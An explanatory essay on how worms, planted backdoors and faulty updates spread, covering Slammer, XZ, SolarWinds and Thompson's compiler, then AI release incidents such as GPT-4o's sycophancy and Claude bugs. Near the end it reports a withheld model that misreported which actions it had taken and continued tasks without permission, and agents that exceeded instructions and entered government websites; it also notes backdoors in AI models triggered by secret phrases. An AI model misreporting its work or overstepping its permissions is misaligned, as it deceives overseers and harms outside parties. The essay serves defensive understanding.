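On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began exploiting the SQL Server defect. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second early on and that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. With these numbers, the model gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. The same group's technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, puts the actual figure at 8.5 seconds, give or take one. The true number of vulnerable machines was probably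 higher than 75,000, which would account for some of the difference.

It takes about 16 doublings to get from one machine to 75,000. At 8.5 seconds each, unchecked exponential growth would take

16.2 × 8.5 ≈ 138 seconds.

The logistic curve is a little slower, reaching half of the machines by then and 90% after about 165 seconds. The real Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. After about three minutes, its copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second and slowing one another down by filling the network connections.

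Many sites began to block Slammer's messages within an hour, which reduced the traffic but saved almost no machines. The worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones, although a patch had been available for six months. Slammer only copied itself, but the resulting congestion contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

More patching would have meant fewer infected machines, but it would not have given people time to respond. If owners had patched 90% of the vulnerable machines, the worm's doubling time would have been ten times as long, or 85 seconds. By the same calculation, the worm would still have reached the remaining 7,500 machines in about 18 minutes.

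### Code Red and WannaCry

Slammer was unusually fast, but owners also failed to keep up with two slower worms.

| Worm | Patch released | Main attack | Computers infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | more than 359,000 in under 14 hours |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | at least 75,000, most within ten minutes |
| WannaCry | March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries |

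The date of the Code Red patch comes from Microsoft's bulletin (2001). *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, dates the patch eight days later.

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. Each copy had to wait for a reply before it could send itself, so it tried only about 11 addresses a second, and the number of infections doubled every 37 minutes. Infections rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Dedicated web servers run all night, so Moore, Shannon and claffy suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users did not know they were running web server software.

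The Code Red worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. That gave computer owners 12 days' warning, and the news covered the threat heavily. Yet in the last week of July, the share of previously infected machines that had the patch grew by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned in August.

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. It spread by itself through a defect in Windows file sharing. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

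The health service's technology agency had told trusts to install the patch eight weeks earlier, and again in late April. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, which had a patch. About 5% of the service's computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches. Suppliers managed some of the hospitals' scanners, so the hospitals could not update those themselves. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the advice, and the agency could not force them to.

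The auditors report that proper firewall settings would have protected even unpatched trusts. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch in the worm, which stopped it from locking more machines.

### Could networks stop a worm automatically?

If people are too slow, the network itself might block a worm. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated this in 2003 for a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second. One method, blacklisting, blocks all traffic from each machine known to have the worm. It contained the worm only if it reacted within 20 minutes. The growth model explains that limit, because an infected machine finds its first victim after an average of

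2³²/(10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds,

or about 20 minutes. If the network blocks each machine sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

The other method, content filtering, blocks every message that contains the worm's code. A single description of the code stops all copies, so the network had two hours to react, but only two minutes against a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second. Slammer was even faster, and at its early rate it would have infected 1% of its targets in about 80 seconds.

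These limits apply when every network filters traffic. When only three-quarters of customer networks did, even the Code Red-like worm reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the 100 largest internet providers covered nearly every route, but a worm sending 100 probes a second still infected 18% of machines through the few that remained, however fast the providers reacted.

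*Internet Quarantine* argued, surely correctly, that patching is too slow to stop a worm that is already spreading. It also questioned whether hundreds of thousands of organisations would trust a central authority to install patches for them. But Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all exploited defects that already had patches, so routine automatic installation could have prevented most of the infections.

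### Automatic updates and safer defaults

No central authority emerged, but large software makers built automatic update systems for their own products. Google's Chrome browser has updated itself in the background since its release in 2008. Windows 10, released in 2015, gave home users little choice about installing security patches.

Software makers also left fewer programs exposed. Windows Server 2003 did not install Microsoft's web server unless an administrator asked for it, and a 2004 update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default. Some governments now require prompt fixes. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, began giving federal agencies deadlines, often two weeks, for fixing defects that attackers were known to be using.

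These changes address the weaknesses that Code Red and Slammer exploited, but it is hard to measure how much each one helped. Attackers' aims changed too, and someone who wants to steal data quietly has little reason to flood the internet.

Automatic updates also conflict with staged rollouts. A maker that sends a patch to 1% of machines and waits a day leaves the other 99% exposed for that day, while one that sends it everywhere at once risks an outage like CrowdStrike's. For a defect already under attack, rolling the patch out over a few hours seems a reasonable compromise. No update system can fix copies the maker cannot reach, such as the software in an old scanner or the published weights of an AI model.

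### How soon do attacks follow disclosure now?

Attackers often have a working attack before the patch comes out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, seven days before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

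VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) seems to contradict this. Among vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% had been exploited by the day they were published, compared with 29% in 2025.

One measure starts from the patch and the other from publication. A few defects that attackers used for months before anyone noticed can also make a mean negative. VulnCheck's figures give a better idea of what prompt patching can achieve. Prompt patching cannot prevent the earliest attacks on nearly a quarter of these vulnerabilities, but owners have some time to patch most of the others. That time can be very short. In 2026, attackers were widely exploiting two defects in WordPress, which runs millions of websites, barely three days after their disclosure, according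 to Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything*.

Organisations, meanwhile, have become slower to patch. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that in 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43 (CyberScoop). That median presumably leaves out vulnerabilities that were never repaired, so the typical delay is longer. Part of the reason is that the median organisation had roughly 50% more of these vulnerabilities to repair (Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*). In Verizon's study, exploited vulnerabilities also overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in 19 years (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

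### When the update carries the worm

Programmers build much of their software from packages, pieces of code that others have published in a shared registry. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key to the developer's npm account, it published infected versions of the developer's packages, which other developers then installed. The worm compromised more than 500 packages, according to the news aggregator Claw Times. A second wave followed in November.

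The usual advice to update promptly protected people from Code Red, but projects that automatically installed the newest version of every package were more likely to be infected by Shai-Hulud. Some package tools now let developers refuse any version that is only a few days old, which gives security companies time to examine it. The delay also holds up security patches, so developers need a way to make exceptions for them.

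A registry's operators can remove infected versions for everyone at once, an advantage over the open internet of 2003. But each owner still has to replace the stolen keys, as after Heartbleed.

### Does AI speed up attack or repair?

*Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary by Thailand's cybersecurity agency, ThaiCERT, describes attackers using AI to break into systems within hours rather than the months they once needed. But Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploited vulnerabilities mainly on slow patching, and expected new AI models to make it worse (CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*). Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, although some malicious programs had begun querying language models while running.

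VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of real attacks on only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI tools, or 1.3%. VulnCheck considers this a strong sign that AI discovery has not yet led to a wave of AI-driven attacks, but the evidence is weaker than that because the figure tracks how vulnerabilities were found, not how attackers exploited them. An attacker could use AI to exploit a vulnerability that a person found, and many of the 1,061 may be too recent for attacks to have come to light. The data also end in June 2026, before the release of the strongest current models.

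AI has helped Linux developers find and fix old defects much faster, and Cisco has released small models that locate known vulnerabilities in a company's code. Faster repair helps less when owners are slow to install patches. Suppose a maker announces a defect and releases the patch on the same day, attackers need 30 days to build an attack, and the owner installs the patch after 43 days. The owner is exposed for 13 days. If AI lets attackers finish in one day, the exposure grows to 42 days. Writing the patch faster would not shorten either exposure, because the attackers and the owner both start from its release. To reduce the exposure to 13 days again, the owner would have to install the patch within 14 days.

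## What if someone plants a defect and hides it?

An accidental defect causes failures in proportion to use, so the more machines run a program, the sooner somebody is likely to notice. A backdoor is a defect that someone hides on purpose to gain access or control, and it need not cause any failures until that person uses it. It can pass every test and reach users through ordinary updates. Until it is used, users may have no failures to report, and wider distribution gives the attacker more machines to exploit.

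Suppose a backdoor opens only for someone who sends a secret 128-bit number. If a billion machines each received a billion random numbers a second for a year, the chance that any of them received the right one would be about

(10⁹ × 10⁹ × 3.2 × 10⁷) / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹³,

or one in ten trillion. By contrast, even an accidental defect that hardly ever troubles a single machine would cause many failures across a billion of them. Random testing would be just as unlikely to reveal concealed behaviour in an AI model that depended on a secret phrase. Defenders therefore have to look for side effects, or for differences between the program they reviewed and the one they are running.

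### How the XZ backdoor got into Linux

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many versions of Linux use. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to its maintainer, Lasse Collin, according to research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The following spring, other people complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". The complainers were probably invented, since many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online.

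By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published their first release in March 2023. Jia Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports on XZ from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service.

The attack itself began in February 2024. Anyone could read XZ's code in its public repository, but Debian, Fedora and many other versions of Linux built the program from a separate package that the maintainer prepared for each release. Such packages normally contain extra, automatically generated files. Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in the public repository, inside files that looked like test data. The script that extracted it and added it to the finished program was only in the release package, so anyone who built XZ from the public code would have got a clean program.

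The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. On Debian, Fedora and some related systems, OpenSSH indirectly loads part of XZ. The backdoor would have let an attacker with the right key run any command on such a server.

Debian added the altered XZ to its "unstable" version on 26 February and to its "testing" version on 5 March. Fedora included it in a beta and in Rawhide, its development version. When a memory-checking tool began to report errors in XZ, Jia Tan published a false explanation and, a day later, a revised backdoor that did not trigger the errors. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt the revised version.

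That same day Andres Freund, a database programmer at Microsoft, privately warned Debian and other Linux makers. Remote logins on his Debian test systems had been using a lot of processor time, and a failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes how he traced the delay to XZ, even though the backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. At first he thought someone had tampered only with Debian's copy. Debian went back to an older version within the day. The first altered release was then 33 days old and had reached mostly pre-release systems.

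### Did openness work, or was it luck?

Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, sees the episode as a sign of open source's strength. Freund could study the code and its history without asking permission, and other programmers quickly helped him analyse it. Debian's unstable and testing versions also worked roughly like a canary release, since their users encountered the problem before it could reach most others. Even if Freund hadn't noticed his slow logins, the memory errors might have led someone else to the backdoor.

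Freund's discovery was arguably luck, since he was not looking for a backdoor. The Intercept (2024) calls the discovery inadvertent, and the delay that led to it was a flaw in the attacker's work. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian*, a Debian developer's audit, concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the tampering. Without the slowdown, the audit estimates, the backdoor would probably have survived for months or years. The developer still thinks people can trust only open source, because outsiders cannot audit anything else.

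These views partly concern different steps of the loop. Openness clearly helped with diagnosis and repair, but detection depended heavily on the attacker's mistake. One case cannot show how often open projects catch backdoors, especially since undiscovered backdoors are missing from the record.

Independent audits could help to separate the two explanations. Suppose two teams search the same packages without sharing results. One finds a backdoors, the other finds b, and m of them are the same. If every backdoor is equally easy to find, the total number is about

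N ≈ ab/m.

If one team finds six defects and the other finds five, with three in common, the estimated total is ten, of which they have found eight. If they have only one in common, the estimate is 30, including 20 that they missed. Teams with similar methods would tend to find the same easy cases, so the estimate would be too low. A project could also let researchers plant harmless changes and measure how many its reviewers catch. A high catch rate would support the argument for openness, while a low one would suggest that the XZ backdoor was caught by luck.

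### How long did the SolarWinds attack go unnoticed?

Attackers can also tamper with a program after its programmers have approved the code. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program for managing computer networks. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network, perhaps as early as January 2019. The attackers first inserted test code as practice, in about September 2019 according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. They inserted the real backdoor in February 2020, and SolarWinds unknowingly distributed it in updates from late March to early June.

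The security company FireEye discovered the attack in November 2020, after noticing that someone had broken into its systems. That was about eight months after the first update with the backdoor, and about 22 months after the attackers may have first broken into SolarWinds.

Careful updating gave little protection because the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation. A company that tried the update on a few machines for several days would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the backdoor but that the attackers exploited fewer than 100, chosen for their intelligence value. Those included nine federal agencies. Because the attackers left the other customers alone, far fewer people had a chance to notice them.

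BTW Media points out that reviewing Orion's source code would not have revealed the backdoor, because the attackers added it while the approved code was being built into the finished product.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had shown decades earlier how wide that gap can be. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a program that a computer can run. The compiler is itself a program, usually compiled by an earlier version of itself. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to use this to hide a backdoor:

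1. Change the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this change.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile and install the altered compiler, then restore the original source.

The source of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler will still put the backdoor into every login program it compiles and both changes into every new compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of "source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He said the same trick could work in other programs that process programs, and even in hardware.

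Thompson had actually built the backdoored compiler. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reproduces his 1975 code, which is only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. He got another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. The group noticed something wrong because, as with XZ, the author had made a mistake. A bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. The group eventually got rid of the backdoor without working out what it was.

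The best reply to Thompson is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, describes and proves correct under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, let A be the suspect compiler and s its source code, and write X(s) for the program that compiler X produces from s. The tester takes a different compiler, T, and makes two programs:

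B = T(s), then C = B(s).

B will usually differ from A because T and A translate code differently. But if A was faithfully compiled from s, A and B both carry out the instructions in s, so they should produce identical output from the same input. Compiling s with A should then reproduce A, and compiling s with B produces C, so C should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's two changes, C will lack them and won't match A.

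This works only if T does not contain a matching backdoor, and if compiling the same code twice gives the same result. The first condition is easier to meet because T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, and the tester can choose it after the attacker has finished. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that he had deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so people still have to read the source to check that it is harmless.

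### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds allow a similar check on ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical copy. Many programs fail this test for innocent reasons, such as recording when they were built. Once a project removes those differences, outsiders can rebuild the program and check that the published copy matches.

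An independent rebuild from approved source could have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, though only someone with access to the company's code could have done it. Rebuilding XZ from the altered release package would not have exposed its backdoor, because the rebuilt version would have contained the same backdoor.

Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, built XZ once from the public code and once from the release package, then compared the results. The central file was 210 kilobytes in the first build and 258 in the second. The backdoor did nothing on NixOS, the version of Linux he was using, so the test found this difference only after he changed a setting to activate it. The same comparison on Debian or Fedora should have worked without that change.

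Comparing the source files directly is less promising. After the attack, one programmer wrote on a Debian (2024) mailing list that automatically checking the package against the public code might have prevented the exposure. Another pointed out on the same list that the backdoor was already in the public code. The check could still have flagged the script that activated it, but harmless differences between a package and its public code are common. Optimized by Otto found one generated file of more than 26,000 lines in a normal XZ release from 2025 that was not in the repository.

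Debian has made the most visible progress. In May 2026 its release team announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages, and began to block new packages that aren't reproducible and existing ones that stop being so (Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*). Existing packages that already aren't reproducible can stay for now, and the team will allow exceptions. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports that on the most common type of processor, 97.2% of packages in the next release were reproducible, compared with 95.6% in the current one.

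The remaining few percent matter disproportionately, because an attacker could choose a package in which a mismatch looks normal. Matching also helps only if independent people do the rebuilding. Levsen counts five or six services that do this for Debian and asks for more, so that users don't have to trust him alone.

### Signed provenance and support for maintainers

Signed provenance is a record of which source code and which automated process produced a package. It often comes with trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts packages from a named build service, so developers don't have to keep a long-lived key that a worm like Shai-Hulud could steal. The Python registry introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). GitHub had planned to let adoption grow gradually but pushed harder for it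 after attacks on npm.

Adoption is still patchy. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (The Crypto Donkey, April 2026) found provenance on only six. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* gives a much higher share. Both are informal counts, one by a pseudonymous blogger and one by a company that scores packages, and they may cover different sets of packages.

Provenance would have made the XZ attack harder if Debian had accepted only packages built automatically from the public code, because Jia Tan would have had to put the activating script where reviewers could see it. But provenance does not prove that nobody tampered with the build process. On 11 May 2026 an attacker took over the real build process of TanStack, a family of web-programming tools, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. All 84 had valid provenance, as Commit's *OIDC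 Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat* reports. Three weeks later, attackers used Red Hat's build process in a similar way.

An outside researcher spotted the TanStack attack within 20 minutes, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Developers who refused versions less than a day old would have avoided it, and npm now offers that option, according to RedMonk. Even a 30-day wait would not have been long enough to avoid the XZ or SolarWinds attacks.

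None of these tools would have relieved the pressure on Collin. Paying maintainers and giving them trustworthy colleagues might have, but it is hard to measure how common this has become. In October 2026, PHP still depended on a few volunteers. Attackers still target such people. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog by a maintainer of JavaScript software, lists several authors of very popular packages whom one campaign targeted. Adding helpers is not enough, because Jia Tan was Collin's helper. Requiring two people to approve each change would also fail if one attacker controlled both accounts, so a funder would do better to pay reviewers whose identities it has checked.

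## How well have staged releases, monitoring and rollback worked for AI models?

AI companies release updates much as other software companies do, with tests, small trials and the option to return to the previous version. They have usually been able to reverse bad updates easily, but noticing them has been much harder. In the three incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail, faulty changes passed the formal checks, and the companies took between three days and five weeks to start undoing them.

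### How an update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually updates ChatGPT. Engineers take an existing model and train it on examples of good answers. The model then answers many prompts, and the engineers score its answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

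OpenAI first runs offline evaluations on a new model, using fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. Experienced staff also spend time talking to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release, though in early 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. For its most capable models, OpenAI has people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave.

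If the results are good, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their usage patterns with those for the old model. It then releases the model more widely and monitors it for problems.

An A/B test of an AI model works like a canary release, but its measurements are harder to interpret than failed web requests. A thumbs-up, for example, records only that someone liked an answer.

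### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own data that something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which it carried out over about 24 hours to avoid causing new failures.

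OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked good alone but combined badly. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new signals weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the data over their impressions and launched the model.

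A larger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users approve of 90% of the old model's rated answers and 91% of the new one's, with 100,000 ratings for each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/100,000 + 0.91 × 0.09/100,000) ≈ 0.13 percentage points,

so the improvement is more than seven standard errors. The test would leave almost no doubt that people preferred the new answers, but a user who gave a thumbs-up to bad advice would have counted in the model's favour. Because OpenAI had also trained the model on such ratings, the test partly checked whether the training had achieved its aim, and could not show whether the aim was right.

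A longer rollout might have helped more. Even a release to 5% of ChatGPT's users would have reached about 25 million people a week, probably enough to produce the complaints that followed the full release. OpenAI would still have had to give those complaints more weight than its favourable ratings.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to consider a trial stage for volunteers, and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a model's launch even when its metrics were good.

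### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the company's first incident to three overlapping bugs in the software and machines that run Claude.

The first bug appeared on 5 August. It sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs, and those servers gave worse answers. About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during the incident. Some had many, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

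On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began making Claude occasionally choose very unlikely words. A person who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug had been hidden by a workaround for an earlier one. Claude writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is and then choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word because different parts of the calculation used different levels of precision, and its engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a defect in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain settings. The same prompt could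 work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. Each bug caused different symptoms on different machines, so the reports did not point to one cause.

Anthropic normally releases changes to a canary group first, but it does not explain why this failed to catch these bugs. One likely reason is that the servers kept returning answers, so checking the canary group for errors and delays would have revealed little. Another is that the misrouting became much worse after a change to traffic flow that nobody expected to affect the quality of answers.

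Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. They were also too noisy. Suppose that Claude completes 80% of test tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. With n tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 0.4/√n. For the fall to equal two standard errors,

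0.0016 = 2 × 0.4/√n,

so n = 250,000. When 16% of requests go astray, the fall is 3.2 points and 625 tasks are enough. These calculations also assume that the tests run on the live service, with its real routing. A test that went straight to the right servers would never detect the misrouting, however many tasks it had. Anthropic said it would now run quality tests continuously on the live service.

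Anthropic's privacy rules slowed diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those users have not sent in as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. Microsoft also had to balance privacy against diagnosis in its crash reports, but it could learn a lot from a program's name and the position of the failed instruction, and a bad answer comes with no equivalent information.

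Anthropic said it had lacked a clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. It could label each complaint with the server and software version that produced the answer, without anyone reading the conversation. A rise in complaints too small to show in the total could then stand out in one group of servers, as errors do in a canary.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

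The second Anthropic incident was a month of complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product built around the models, not in the models themselves.

On 4 March Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter delays, which Anthropic judged a good trade. Users soon said the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

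The tests had measured the loss correctly, but the company misjudged what users wanted. Users' behaviour could easily have misled it again, since people who keep a default may not have thought about it.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code was supposed to delete its earlier reasoning once and then carry on normally, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used its tools oddly.

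The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

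On 16 April Anthropic told the models to keep their text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the instructions to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but this drop appeared in two models, and removing a sentence has little downside.

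Anthropic now plans to test every change to these instructions on each model, and to gradually release any change that might make the models less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public, which matters because employees are useful as first users only if they run what customers will get.

### What the checks missed

| Change | Why earlier checks missed it | Days until the first fix or reversal |
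|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No test for sycophancy, and trial users approved | 3 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | Few requests affected at first, and noisy evaluations | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | No test for unexpected characters | 8 |
| Claude: dropped words | Appeared only with certain settings | about 9 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | Tests showed a small loss, which the company accepted | 34 |
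| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Appeared only after an idle hour, and other experiments hid it | 15 |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | Evaluations too narrow | 4 |

Users' reactions were important in detecting all three problems, although engineers were already investigating earlier complaints when they found the last fault in Claude Code. Complaints were more useful than approval because many described a particular failure, whereas a rating gives a company far less information. Anthropic credits people who posted specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults.

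Complaints are still a slow way to detect problems. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, Anthropic had trouble telling reports of real problems from ordinary grumbling. Complaints also depend on users noticing that an answer is bad. A programmer sees when code does not run, but someone who gets a wrong answer to a medical question may never find out.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. Both companies admit embarrassing mistakes, which makes their accounts more believable on those points. Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand is harder to verify. The companies also chose which incidents to describe, and could not describe any they had not noticed. Neither published a count of the bad updates its tests stopped, so these three incidents don't show how often the tests work.

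### Staged access, from GPT-2 to GPT-6.1 Astra

AI companies also stage releases to limit misuse, which means choosing the first users differently. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

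Each stage gave everyone a more capable model. Because OpenAI was publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a model, it could hold back the next stage but could not take back what it had already released. It also could not stop others from training similar models, and two researchers had trained one by August.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let people send requests to its servers, at first through a waiting list. This made rollback possible and let the company cut off individual users. Selling access this way became normal for the most capable models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "learning from iterative deployment" among the company's principles.

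Restrictions tightened again in 2026, as models became good at finding and exploiting security defects. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. In September, OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), the first model it placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown defects in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

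A restricted release gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same help. It is less useful for learning about misuse. An ordinary canary group should resemble the users who come later, but here the company deliberately picks trustworthy organisations for the first stage, and these are the least likely to misuse the model. Good behaviour among 50 vetted organisations is therefore weak evidence of how millions of strangers would use the model.

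Some models never reach even a restricted release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and had not taken. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

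Press reports differed on whether this was a cancellation. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI would focus on making future models safer. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The decision is the clearest public case of pre-release tests stopping a major model because of its behaviour. In May 2025, OpenAI said it used its deception tests mostly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. Sixteen months later, deception was one of its two reasons for withholding a model, so the promise it made after the GPT-4o incident seems to have had some effect. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites.

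OpenAI still judges its own models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

A model can also do harm before its release, because the company's own staff use it. An internal trial of an agent that can act on the internet is already a form of release, since the agent can affect people outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage, with its own tests and close monitoring.

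### Forecasting rare failures before release

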